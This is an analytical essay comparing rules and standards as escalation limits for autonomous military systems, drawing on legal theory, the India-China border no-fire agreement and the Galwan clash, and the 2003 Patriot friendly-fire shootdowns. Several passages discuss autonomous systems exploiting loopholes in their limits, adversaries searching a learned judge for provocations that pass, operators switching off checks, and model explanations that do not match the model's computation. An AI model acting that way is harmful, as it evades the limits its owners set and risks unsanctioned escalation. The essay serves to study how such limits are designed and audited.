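# Rules versus standards for limiting escalation by autonomous military systems

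## Rules, standards and what an escalation limit has to do

Legal theorists sort commands into rules and standards. Whoever writes a rule, such as "no driving above 55 miles per hour", fixes its content before anyone acts, so applying it takes only facts. A standard, such as "drive safely", gets its content when somebody applies it to a case. Most writing on the difference concerns courts, police and regulators, but militaries face the same choice when they write limits for an autonomous system, a machine that, once activated, can select and carry out actions without further human input. Air-defence batteries, armed drones and uncrewed boats can all work this way to some degree. Their owners want them to fight when ordered to, but not to start or widen a fight that no government chose. An escalation limit is a condition that stops a military action, or refers it to a person, because the action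 could widen or intensify a conflict.

Imagine an armed drone boat on patrol near a foreign navy. Its owner could write the limit as a rule: do not go within 500 metres of a foreign warship. Or the owner could write a standard: avoid provocative manoeuvres. On a quiet day the two versions give the same answers. They come apart in cases like these:

| What the boat proposes to do | 500-metre rule | "Avoid provocative manoeuvres" |
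|---|---|---|
| Pass slowly at 450 m in a strait with no room to go wider | Stops it | Lets it through |
| Go in to 300 m to pick up a sailor who has fallen overboard | Stops it | Almost certainly lets it through |
| Run straight at the warship at 40 knots and turn away at 600 m | Lets it through | Stops it |
| Point a fire-control radar at the warship from 3 km | Lets it through | Unclear: is that a manoeuvre? |
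| Cross the warship's bow at 700 m, a day after the two navies had a collision | Lets it through | Depends on who is judging |

The slow pass and the rescue are false blocks, harmless actions that the limit stops. The high-speed run is a missed escalation, an escalatory action that the limit allows. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it forbids acts that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, and under-inclusive when it permits acts that its purpose gives reason to forbid. The 500-metre rule has both faults. The standard avoids them, at least in theory, because its wording does little more than restate the purpose. Its weakness is that competent officers could disagree about the cases in the bottom two rows, and the owner may learn how the boat interprets "provocative" only after it has acted.

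The rule also needs some interpretation. Its predicate, the condition that a person or machine must find true or false, is "within 500 metres". Whoever writes the rule has to say where on the hull to measure from, and whether a drifting boat breaks the rule when the warship closes on it. Adding a sentence to the rule settles questions like these, but would do much less to settle what provokes a foreign captain.

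### Kaplow's arithmetic

The best-known account of the choice, Kaplow's (1992) economic analysis *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is set. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets its content afterwards, when an official decides the case. Whoever writes a rule does the research and argues over the threshold once, in advance. A standard is quick to write, but the people who act under it and the officials who later judge them must each do part of that work again.

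The trade comes down to a break-even condition. Let F be the cost of writing the command and c the cost of each application, with R for the rule and S for the standard, and let n be the number of applications. The rule costs F_R + n·c_R in total and the standard costs F_S + n·c_S. The rule is therefore cheaper when

n > (F_R − F_S) / (c_S − c_R)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a navy spends 1,000 staff hours on the 500-metre rule, studying past encounters and deciding what counts as a warship, and 50 hours on the wording of the standard. Checking a distance against a radar log takes 0.1 hours, while getting officers to decide whether a manoeuvre was provocative takes 2 hours. The rule therefore takes 950 more hours to write but saves 1.9 hours each time it is applied, so it breaks even after 500 applications. After 100 applications, the rule has taken 1,010 hours in total and the standard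 250; after 2,000, the rule has taken 1,200 and the standard 4,050.

A court applies a negligence standard only when something has gone wrong, so the number of applications, n, can stay small. Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* therefore restates the cost of a standard as the cost of judicial enforcement multiplied by the expected number of accidents. An escalation limit must be applied to each manoeuvre before the boat carries it out, and a boat that checks its course once a second passes 500 applications in under nine minutes. If the number of applications were the only consideration, a rule would be clearly better than a standard.

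That figure overstates the rule's advantage, though. The saving comes from reusing the same content, and encounters at sea differ. A rule that handled straits, rescues, high-speed runs and the aftermath of collisions correctly would need many clauses, some of which might apply only once in a decade, while a standard requires no extra work for cases that never arise.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a command if they can easily find out what it requires of an act they are considering. Rules are usually easier to look up than standards. The drone boat's engineers are the ones who need to find out, and they can build to a limit of 500 metres. If they are told to avoid provocation, they have to guess how an admiral or a board of inquiry would judge manoeuvres that nobody has made yet, and design the boat around that guess.

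Posner objected that nobody has the numbers the model requires. A legislature would need to know the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, and the chance of an accident among people who know the law and among those who don't. Collecting these figures also costs money, so the legislature must decide whether a study is worthwhile, then whether to study that question, and so on without end. If hearings and studies did supply all the figures, the legislature would also learn the best content for the rule and might as well enact it. In practice, Posner observed, legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier law.

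Part of this objection does not apply to the naval case. A navy can probably estimate its drafting and checking hours well enough to tell whether it is above or below 500. But it cannot estimate the harm from deciding a case wrongly, which the simple formula leaves out, because that figure would have to come from the incident the limit exists to prevent.

### Rules that misfire

The standard illustration of a rule going wrong is a ban on vehicles in a public park, which the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined in 1958. The ban plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars is open to argument. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of doubt. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller replied the same year with a case from the core, in which some citizens want to mount a truck from the Second World War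 on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but a ban meant to keep the park quiet and safe gives no reason to keep it out.

Both problems arise at sea. "Warship" has a penumbra of unclear cases, such as a coastguard cutter with a deck gun or a trawler crewed by naval militia, and better definitions will shrink it. The sailor overboard is a case like Fuller's truck. No definition of "warship" or "metre" will help there, because the rule's words are clear but conflict with its purpose.

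Some lawyers have concluded from such examples that the words of a rule never really bind anyone. *Formalism* (Schauer, 1988) rejected that conclusion and argued that language sometimes can and should restrict decision-makers. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) argued that a rule exists only to the extent that people treat the generalisation behind it as a reason to act even where it gives the wrong result. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, rests on a generalisation about age and responsibility that lawmakers know is false of some careful fifteen-year-olds and some reckless adults. An official who treats the age as a rule will apply it even in those cases, while one who treats it as a rule of thumb will set it aside whenever it conflicts with its purpose. On this account, a 500-metre limit is only advice if the boat's software may set it aside whenever it calculates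 that no harm will follow.

Schauer's account of rules suggests a reason to want a machine to obey a limit even when the limit is wrong. He thought the usual appeals to certainty and predictability were often overstated, and focused instead on rules as a way of allocating power. In his example, a traffic officer enforcing a 55-mile-per-hour limit may measure a car's speed and write the ticket, but she has no power to decide which speeds are unlawful or whom to excuse. If she were told to "ensure safe driving" instead, she would have both powers. The case for holding her to the rule therefore depends on how far her superiors trust her to pick out the exceptions.

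Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 500-metre rule stops 1,000 approaches, of which 950 would have been escalatory and 50 harmless. If the boat's software had authority to make exceptions, it might correctly allow 40 of the 50 harmless approaches and wrongly allow 19 (2 per cent) of the escalatory ones. Mistakes would fall from 50, all of them harmless approaches blocked, to 29, of which 19 would be escalatory approaches allowed. A navy that would not accept 19 provocations in exchange for 40 harmless passages has a good reason to make the software follow the rule, even when the rule blocks a harmless approach.

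A rule can also be stretched to cover cases its wording leaves out. Schauer noted that admitting a guide dog to a restaurant with a "no dogs" sign looks like a smaller assertion of authority than stretching the sign to keep out bears and pigs, but that this impression depends on which official mistakes one thinks are worse. For the drone boat, wrongly making an exception is the worse mistake. Software that excuses itself from the limit may set off an escalation, whereas little harm is done if it stretches the limit to rule out charging at a warship, even when the boat would turn away at 600 metres. This doesn't carry over to an air-defence battery, because people it protects can die if it holds fire. Schauer treated strict rule-following and case-by-case judgment as ends of a continuum, with rules that hold presumptively but not conclusively in between. Hybrid designs, which combine a fixed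 rule with case-by-case judgment, also fall between the two ends.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the case against rules in *Problems with Rules* (1995). Rules become outdated as circumstances change. People who know exactly what a rule forbids can do harm while staying just within it. And a rigid rule often hides discretion without removing it, as when police or juries quietly decline to apply a law they find too harsh.

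Evasion is a worse problem at sea than in most of domestic law, because a professional opponent will look for gaps in the rule. A navy that learns of the 500-metre figure can steer its ships at the drone boats to herd them out of a strait, or provoke them from just outside that distance. Hidden discretion is also a problem, because an operator whose boat keeps stopping for no good reason will be tempted to lower the threshold or switch the check off, perhaps without leaving a record. Against a patient adversary, these objections seem at least as strong as Schauer's argument, and they are the main reason to doubt that a distance rule could ever be a sufficient limit.

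### Lines that an adversary can see

It also helps if the other side can recognise the limit. In *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, Schelling (1957) asked how enemies who cannot or will not negotiate still manage to keep a war limited. He argued that each side looks for a stopping place that it expects the other to single out too, and that such places tend to differ in kind from their surroundings, such as a river, a political boundary or a whole class of weapon. Two armies can arrive at "no gas" without communicating, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and on what occasions, which they cannot settle without talking. "Avoid provocative manoeuvres" has the same problem, because each navy can sincerely believe that it is complying while the other sees repeated violations.

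The Korean War is the usual example. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* lists what each side refrained from doing. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China or use nuclear weapons. Its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan or bomb South Korea, and they fired on American ships only from the shore. Within those limits the fighting was as dense as in the world wars. One war is weak evidence for a theory of tacit bargains, and some of this restraint may have come from a lack of means. Still, the limits that held were all ones that a pilot or a general could recognise at once, and none restricted the intensity of the fighting.

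Schelling's argument favours limits that are simple and that outsiders can observe. Many rules have both qualities, but writing a limit as a rule does not guarantee either. If the 500-metre threshold exists only in the boat's software, the other navy cannot rely on it. If the boat's own navy announces it, 500 stands out slightly more than 430 would, because it is a round number, but both are much less conspicuous than a coastline. A rule with forty clauses about sea state, vessel class and time of day would be no easier for an opponent to recognise than a standard, even if its author fixed every clause in advance.

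### Timing, complexity and legibility

Discussions of rules and standards often conflate three properties of a command: when someone decides its content, how complex that content is, and whether people can tell what it requires. This is easy to do because the usual examples differ in all three. The content of a speed limit is set early, simple and easy to know, while the content of "drive reasonably" is decided later, depends on many facts and is hard to know in advance.

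Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, pulled some of them apart with a single example, based on an American regulation that retires airline pilots at sixty. He wrote the limit in three ways:

- No person may fly a commercial airliner after his sixtieth birthday.
- No person may fly one if he poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- No person may fly one if he falls into any of the disqualifying combinations in a set of tables, which cover age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and other measures.

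The content of the tables is fixed as early as that of the birthday rule, so by timing both are rules. The tables may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones much better, but they are laborious to apply, and few pilots could say offhand whether they were still allowed to fly. Diver used "transparency" for words with a settled meaning, "accessibility" for ease of application and "congruence" for fit with the purpose, and he found that improving one tends to worsen another. Exempting "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-olds from the birthday rule would make its meaning less clear, while exempting those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes would give a clear test that has little to do with flying. Kaplow, too, insisted that a law's complexity is a separate question from when it gets its content.

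The separation matters a good deal when a learned judge applies the limit, meaning a model trained on data to decide whether a proposed action meets a standard. Suppose the navy trains one on thousands of encounters that officers have labelled provocative or harmless. Before deployment it freezes the model, so that training stops and the same input always gives the same output. The model's answer to every possible input is then fixed in advance, so by timing alone it is a rule. It is an extreme version of Diver's tables, with millions or billions of numerical parameters in place of the rows, and nobody can read it. Its owner still discovers what it forbids one case at a time, as a litigant discovers what "reasonable" means, which is why people also describe such a model as applying a standard. The argument depends on the freezing, because the content can still shift after deployment if the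 supplier keeps retraining the model or if its answers are partly random.

Some legal scholars have anticipated law of roughly this kind. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) predicted that lawmakers would state a goal and machines would translate it into "micro-directives", a vast catalogue of simple commands covering every situation a citizen might face. They argued that the result would have the benefits of both rules and standards without the drawbacks of either. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argued more modestly that computers will get better at predicting how officials apply a standard, which will reduce the uncertainty that counts against standards.

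Half of the promise holds for the drone boat, which gets a clear yes or no for each manoeuvre. But a commander deciding tonight whether to send it through a strait tomorrow does not get a clear account of what it will do there, because clear answers in individual cases do not make the overall limit clear. Endicott and Yeung (2021) raised a related objection to computed, personalised law. They held that its benefits are legitimate only where they respect the agency of individuals and the agency that a state ought to accord to itself. The point about the state also applies with some force to a navy that cannot say what its own boats will treat as a provocation.

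The learned judge also changes the result of Kaplow's break-even formula. Suppose training it takes 3,000 hours, three times the effort that went into the distance rule. Each check then takes a fraction of a second of computing time, as an automated distance check does. The denominator of the formula, which is the difference between the two, is therefore close to zero. Frequent use gives the simple rule little advantage over a model, although it gave the rule a large one over a panel of officers.

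What remains is the cost of mistakes. Write e for the average cost of errors per application, with M for the model. The model repays its extra 2,000 hours when

n · (e_R − e_M) > 2,000

Suppose that the distance rule wrongly stops one manoeuvre in a hundred, the model wrongly stops one in a thousand, and each false block wastes an hour of patrol. The model then saves 0.009 hours per check and breaks even after about 222,000 checks, which takes less than three days at one check a second. Now suppose that in every million checks, or about every twelve days at that pace, the model also misses one escalation that the distance rule would have caught. Over those million checks the model saves 9,000 hours of patrol, roughly a boat's year at sea. Its advantage disappears if a missed escalation does more harm than losing that much patrol time, and a clash between two navies would do far more.

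So the choice can depend on an error rate of one in a million, which somebody has to establish. If N independent tests produce no failures, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the model misses fewer than one escalation in a million checks would therefore take about three million varied tests without a miss. A navy is unlikely to have that many recorded encounters. It could simulate them, but the result would then depend on how accurately the simulator represents foreign captains' reactions. The distance rule avoids most of this testing because its engineers can reason about a single comparison and check that the program behaves correctly at 499, 500 and 501 metres. They can know what the limit does this way, although they can't prove that 500 metres was a wise choice.

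### What an audit needs

Auditability is the degree to which people can test a limit before use, replay a decision afterwards, say what caused it and let an outsider check it. A limit can do well on some of these and badly on others.

Diver sketched a test that could be run on any version of the boat's limit before it is used. A sample of the people who must apply a command are given a set of hypothetical cases. The share of their answers that match the author's intended answers measures congruence, their agreement with one another measures transparency, and the time they take measures accessibility. Diver rightly called these measures expensive proxies. But a navy could put the same 500 encounters to twenty officers and to a trained model acting as judge, and check how often the officers agree among themselves before blaming the model for disagreeing with them. Experiments on language models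 as judges of military action amount to tests of this kind. A good score on 500 encounters, however, is weak evidence of how well the judge will handle an encounter that differs from all of them.

Investigators can replay a frozen model's decision more easily than people often assume. If the boat has logged every input and the navy has kept the exact version of the model and its settings, they can run the decision again and get the same answer. To replay the distance rule, they need only positions and times. They cannot replay a watch officer's decision, because nobody can recreate his state of mind at 3:40 in the morning. Militaries already accept this limitation, because many rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and how units may use force, are standards despite the name, and officers apply them under pressure.

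The cause of a failure is harder to find when a learned model made the decision. If a boat under the distance rule ends up at 300 metres, the position was wrong, the program was wrong, or somebody chose or changed the number, and an engineer can usually tell which. An officer can give reasons, though he may have arrived at them later. With a learned model, investigators can change one input at a time and rerun the decision. If lowering the warship's speed changes the answer, speed made the difference in that case. But the test does not show what the model has learned about speed in general, so it is of limited help in preventing the next failure. A written explanation from the model is weaker evidence than it seems, because it need not match the computation that produced the answer.

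An outsider's check matters more for an escalation limit than for most software, because the outsider who most needs reassurance may be the adversary. The other navy can check compliance with the 500-metre rule using its own radar. To check the learned judge, it would need the model and the inputs, which no navy would willingly hand over. An opponent with a copy could search it for provocations that get through, which is an automated version of Sunstein's evasion problem. A neutral inspector might examine the model under seal, but the adversary would then have to trust the inspector. Even under the distance rule, radar shows only where the boat went, so the other navy couldn't tell whether a boat stayed 600 metres off because of the limit or because it had no reason to go closer.

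## A ban on firing near a border: India and China since 1996

Since November 1996, India and China have had a distance rule much like the drone boat's. Neither army may open fire within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, the working boundary between them in the Himalayas. The two countries fought a war over the frontier in 1962 and have never agreed on a border. In 1993 they promised to respect the line while they negotiated, and a second agreement in 1996 set out what their soldiers could do near it. For more than 23 years after that, no soldier died in a clash there. On 15 June 2020, at least 24 soldiers died in a clash in which nobody fired a shot.

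### What the agreements fixed and what they left open

Article VI of the 1996 agreement contains the ban and also covers blasting, hazardous chemicals and hunting with guns. It exempts training on firing ranges, as Liu noted in *Why are Indian and Chinese soldiers fighting with fists, sticks and rocks?* Other clauses are much less exact. The table sorts the main ones, drawing on Liu and on *Key Developments in the Sino–Indian CBM Process*, where Devabhaktuni, Rudolph and Sevak summarize both agreements.

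| Clause | Kind | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Do not open fire within 2 km of the line, except on ranges (1996) | Rule | Where the line runs |
| Do not fly combat aircraft within 10 km of the line without notice (1996) | Rule | Where the line runs |
| Give notice of exercises involving a brigade group of 5,000 troops (1996) | Rule | Very little |
| Limit tanks, missiles, howitzers of 75 mm or more and mortars of 120 mm or more (1996) | Exact categories without ceilings | How many of each |
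| Keep forces near the line at the "minimum level" compatible with friendly relations (1993) | Standard | How many troops that is |
| In a face-off, exercise self-restraint and take "all necessary steps" to avoid escalation (1996) | Standard | What restraint requires once somebody pushes |
| Do not use or threaten force "by any means" (1993) | A flat ban with a vague predicate | Whether a shove or a blocked path is force |

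The calibres are precise, but they only define which guns the agreement limits. The two governments left the permitted numbers for later talks.

The term "minimum level" has constrained neither army much. Together, the two sides still had more than 100,000 troops on the frontier in late 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, recalled in *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar in Lok Sabha* (2024) that his government had considered the concentration of troops in 2020 a breach of both agreements. In September 2026, India's defence ministry called the Indian deployment "robust" and gave no figures for it (Pasricha, *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*, 2026).

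Later agreements turned parts of the self-restraint clause into rules. A 2005 protocol required patrols that met on disputed ground to use banners to ask the other side to turn back, and a 2013 agreement barred each side from tailing the other's patrols there.

### The fight in the Galwan valley

On 5 May 2020 Indian and Chinese troops scuffled in Ladakh, at the western end of the frontier. About 5,000 Chinese troops then moved into at least three areas that China claimed but had not previously held in strength. One was the Galwan river valley, where both armies had tacitly treated a large bend in the river as the limit of their patrols. In June they agreed to withdraw from the valley, but within days each accused the other of breaking the agreement.

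International Crisis Group's *Thin Ice in the Himalayas* (2023) gives two conflicting accounts of what started the fight. India said that Chinese troops had tried to put up a structure on the Indian side. Chinese sources said that Indian soldiers had crossed into Chinese-held ground to check that an observation post had been taken down, and had burned tents on the way. The soldiers fought hand to hand with stones, metal clubs and rods studded with nails, and some drowned after falling into the freezing river.

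The Indian army reported 20 deaths, and Liu put the number of injured Indians at 76. China released no figure for eight months and then acknowledged four deaths. Mithun MK noted in *ITBP Chief Confirms Ongoing China Face-Offs In Arunachal* (2026) that several reports suggested a higher Chinese toll.

The Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi asked why the government had sent soldiers into danger unarmed. Jaishankar replied that the soldiers were armed, as troops always are when they leave a post, and had not used their weapons because of the 1996 and 2005 agreements. Factly's *What are the agreements between India-China that call for restraint* records the exchange.

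### Did the rule fail or work?

The firing ban was under-inclusive. It was meant to stop border encounters from growing into battles, but it did not cover most ways of killing without guns or explosives. Firstpost's *Galwan Valley face-off* (2020) argued that the ban's drafters had obviously not foreseen soldiers using blunt force to kill. International Crisis Group described the studded clubs as a way around the ban. There had been warnings, and Factly mentions an earlier face-off at Pangong Lake, also in Ladakh, that injured 72 soldiers.

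The ban may even have made the gap worth exploiting, because when neither side may shoot, the side with more troops present has an advantage. Before 2020 that side was India, and International Crisis Group reported that India's numbers mattered to China because of the ban on firearms.

But the agreements also covered brawling. In 1993 the two countries promised not to use force by any means, and the duty of self-restraint applies to clubs as much as to rifles. On 15 June soldiers broke both of these broad clauses but obeyed the narrower ban on firing. A soldier in the middle of a fight would almost certainly know if he was raising a rifle, but he could not easily tell when he had stopped showing restraint, because a shove, a thrown stone and a blow with an iron bar differ by degrees.

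This is also the best evidence that the rule worked, because armed men saw comrades beaten to death and did not shoot. In 1967 a confrontation at Nathu La, a pass further east, did turn into a gunfight. Firstpost puts the dead at around 80 Indians and more than 300 Chinese, though the Chinese figure is an Indian estimate. Even if that estimate is several times too high, far more people died at Nathu La than at Galwan.

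It is harder to say how much of the restraint came from the agreement. Kim and Singh, writing for the United States Institute of Peace after the clash, credited agreements on rules of engagement with preventing a crisis for 25 years. But the last deadly clash before Galwan was in 1975, so 21 of the 45 years without deaths came before the 1996 agreement. Jaishankar was defending his government when he gave the agreements as the reason for the restraint, and nobody has published the Chinese soldiers' orders. Both armies also belong to nuclear powers and had strong reasons to fear a battle. The ban probably helped by reinforcing a habit soldiers already had, but probably less than its admirers claim.

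The quiet years were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. In 2019 the Indian government told parliament that more than 1,000 transgressions of the line between 2016 and 2018 had caused no casualties. By the 3/N formula, that record does not rule out a true rate of three bloody clashes per thousand transgressions. India counted 663 Chinese crossings on foot in 2019, so that rate would have meant about two bloody clashes a year.

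### Two kilometres from where?

A soldier applying the ban needs to know his own position and where the line is. Satellite navigation gives his position to within a few metres, but the two governments have never marked the line on the ground. India places the line where it stood on 8 September 1962, and China where it stood on 7 November 1959. India says it is 3,488 kilometres long, and China says about 2,000.

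The disagreement varies along the frontier. On the north bank of Pangong Lake, eight mountain spurs run down towards the water; India claims the ground as far as the eighth and China as far as the second. In Arunachal Pradesh, the Indian state at the eastern end, India places the boundary along the crest of the mountains. Sanjay Kulkarni, a retired Indian general, says in Rana's *‘Face-offs with pla not new, but we must be alert’* (2026) that China rejects that boundary and holds that, even if it were valid, it would run along the valley floor.

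India's and China's versions of the line can differ by much more than the two kilometres in the no-fire rule. In April 2013 Chinese troops camped at Depsang, in Ladakh, 19 kilometres inside the line as India sees it. China said they were on its own side, so the two versions must be at least 19 kilometres apart there. If the gap is exactly 19 kilometres, and each army applies the rule to two kilometres either side of its own line, the two no-fire bands leave a 15-kilometre strip between them. Soldiers could shoot at each other in that strip, in the middle of the disputed ground, without breaking the rule on either army's map.

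A more carefully drafted rule could ban firing anywhere between the two lines and for two kilometres beyond each, which at Depsang would make a zone 23 kilometres wide. Drawing that zone would require both sides' maps. The two governments began exchanging maps in 2000, but each exaggerated its claims, and the exchange stopped in 2002. They had anticipated the difficulty in Article X of the 1996 agreement, under which some clauses cannot take full effect until the two sides agree where the line runs.

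The ban survived all this because soldiers followed a simpler rule than the one in its text, which was not to shoot when patrols met. Factly cites defence experts who describe a custom of pointing rifle barrels at the ground during these meetings. Soldiers need no map to follow this rule, and everyone present can tell when somebody breaks it. In this it resembles the conspicuous lines that Schelling expected enemies to settle on. A machine programmed from Article VI alone would have the two-kilometre limit but not the custom.

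### After Galwan

Within a week of the clash, Indian newspapers reported that the army had given field commanders freedom to authorise firearms in extraordinary circumstances. If so, the flat ban now had an exception, which was a standard. The change addressed the complaint that soldiers should not have to die for a treaty. It also meant that Chinese patrols could no longer count on a brawl ending without gunfire, which might discourage brawls or lead somebody to shoot first.

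On 7 September 2020 soldiers fired into the air near the south bank of Pangong Lake, the first shots either army had acknowledged on the frontier in 45 years. Each army blamed the other, and nobody was hurt. Three days later the foreign ministers agreed in Moscow that their troops should disengage. Soldiers brawled again in December 2022 at Yangtse in Arunachal Pradesh, and men on both sides were injured, but nobody fired. Two incidents are too few to show whether the new orders changed how soldiers behaved.

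The two governments then put more effort into keeping patrols apart. They set up buffer zones at several places where troops had confronted each other, and on 21 October 2024 they agreed on patrolling at Depsang and Demchok, the last two areas of the Ladakh standoff. Indian patrols would again go up to points 10 to 13 at Depsang, according to RANE's *After a tense few years India and China try to turn down* (2024), and both sides would reportedly limit the size of patrols and coordinate their timing. These rules have an advantage over the firing ban, because two armies can agree on a numbered point and a time of day without agreeing on where the line runs. Jaishankar said the steps taken at a few of the other friction points were temporary and open to revision.

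The 2024 agreement covered only Ladakh, and the 2026 face-offs took place at the other end of the frontier, in Arunachal Pradesh. People there noticed Chinese troops and graffiti from July, and in October the head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, Shatrujeet Singh Kapoor, confirmed that face-offs were continuing. Free Press Journal's *China Responds To Reports Of India-China Border Face-Offs In Arunachal Pradesh* (2026) reports that India blamed Chinese departures from established patrolling patterns, while China insisted that its patrols complied with the agreements. Because the two governments have not agreed on where the line runs, both may believe what they say. Commanders held talks in September and again in November. After the November talks, a source said that de-escalation was visible on the ground, according to Bhattacharjya's *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions*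 (2026).

### A patrol that knew only the two-kilometre rule

According to Mithun MK, Kapoor also said that every border battalion of his force now had a drone platoon, though he did not describe the drones as autonomous. Suppose that one of the armies had sent an autonomous patrol of a tracked vehicle and a few small drones into the Galwan valley on 15 June 2020, and that its only escalation limit was Article VI's ban on firing and blasting within two kilometres.

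An autonomous system would have been more dependable than the soldiers in one respect, because it would not have opened fire out of fear or anger and its owner could have let it be destroyed without losing anyone.

It would have been free to do everything else that was done that night. It could have driven past the bend in the river, pulled down an observation post and set fire to tents. It could have rammed a line of soldiers on a narrow bank or dropped rocks on them from the air. If they had retreated, it could have followed them. It would have had no reason to stop and hold up a banner, or to call for a meeting of commanders.

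The ban might even have allowed the vehicle to shoot. If its software checked only the vehicle's own position, it could have reversed to 2.1 kilometres from the line and fired a heavy machine gun at men standing on the line. Checking the target's distance from the line as well would prevent that shot, provided the software had the right line. A rule against touching people or structures would prevent the ramming and the demolition, and engineers could test it before deployment. The vehicle could still block the only path out of the valley, and someone would have to judge whether that was self-restraint.

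## A classification rule inside a weapon: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The imagined patrol at Galwan would have needed to know where the line ran to obey its two-kilometre rule, whereas an air-defence crew needs to know what kind of object is flying towards it and may have less than a minute to find out. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries identified incoming objects using criteria that engineers had programmed into a computer beforehand. The Army introduced Patriot, which combines a ground radar with missile launchers, in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles.

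American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. Neither accident widened the war, because both aircraft belonged to the coalition. Mistakenly shooting down a neutral country's aircraft might have widened it, and the US Navy had already shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air 655, in 1988.

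### From a radar track to a launch

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, noted that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own transmissions. Two accounts, the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) and Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, together explain how an object in the sky became a target:

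1. The radar detects the object and the computer follows it as a track.
2. The computer compares the track's flight profile, meaning how it moves through the air, with programmed criteria for each kind of threat.
3. The battery sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A transponder on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and a missing reply is one of the criteria for a hostile missile.
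4. If the track meets the criteria, the crew's display shows the symbol for that threat.
5. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

Steps 2 to 4 apply a rule. The rules of engagement then let the crew fire in self-defence at a track the computer had classed as an anti-radiation missile.

### The Tornado

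Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot of the second had just begun his descent, which a press report in the AI Incident Database describes as a rapid one from 23,000 feet. A Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the track, got no reply and launched. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

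The crew were watching up to 50 tracks at the time, according to FlightGlobal (2004), and their battery had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. The British board of inquiry put their time to decide at about one minute, whereas Hawley gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. The difference matters because the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, if the crew had held fire. They could have spent part of a minute waiting, but ten seconds would have left them almost no time to do so.

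The computer classed the descent as a missile attack because its criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The board called these criteria "very broad" and concluded that they should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the criteria. The published British summary gives no speeds or angles, so outsiders cannot check how broad they were.

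The Patriot's definition of a missile was over-inclusive because it covered too many tracks. Since meeting the definition permitted fire, the rule was under-inclusive as a limit on shooting, and it allowed shots that it should have stopped given its purpose. The drone boat's 500-metre rule was also over-inclusive, but it had the opposite effect of stopping harmless manoeuvres.

The fault stayed hidden on other flights because their IFF transponders worked. The board concluded that an encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the classification, whatever its flight path, so an aircraft with a working transponder could descend like a missile without being in danger. When the Tornado's transponder failed, only the flight-profile criterion could still have excluded the aircraft, and its approved approach to a friendly airfield met that criterion for a missile.

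### A false track and an order to get ready

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired. As Hawley describes it, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. The system could then select a target but could not fire at it until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley writes that this was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker, which found no ballistic missile and locked on to an F/A-18 near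 Karbala. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. UPI (2003) reported that he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last email home.

Other accounts differ on the mechanism. According to US Central Command's summary, in a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. A Center for Naval Analyses study, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, describes an operator approving the computer's recommendation without independent scrutiny, which is hard to reconcile with an automatic launch. If Hawley is right, tighter criteria might not have saved White, because the computer was classifying something that did not exist. The new safeguard also helped cause the accident, because it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire.

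Between the two losses, on 25 March, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar after the battery targeted it, FlightGlobal reported. According to the Defense Science Board, the US aircrew believed the battery was hostile. If the aircraft and the battery had belonged to rival countries, the radar lock and the shot in reply would have been a clash that neither government had ordered.

### Which faults belonged to the rule

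Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). So the cause had to lie in what the crew had been given to work with. The British board named eight contributory factors, which the table separates.

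| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had classed as a missile |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
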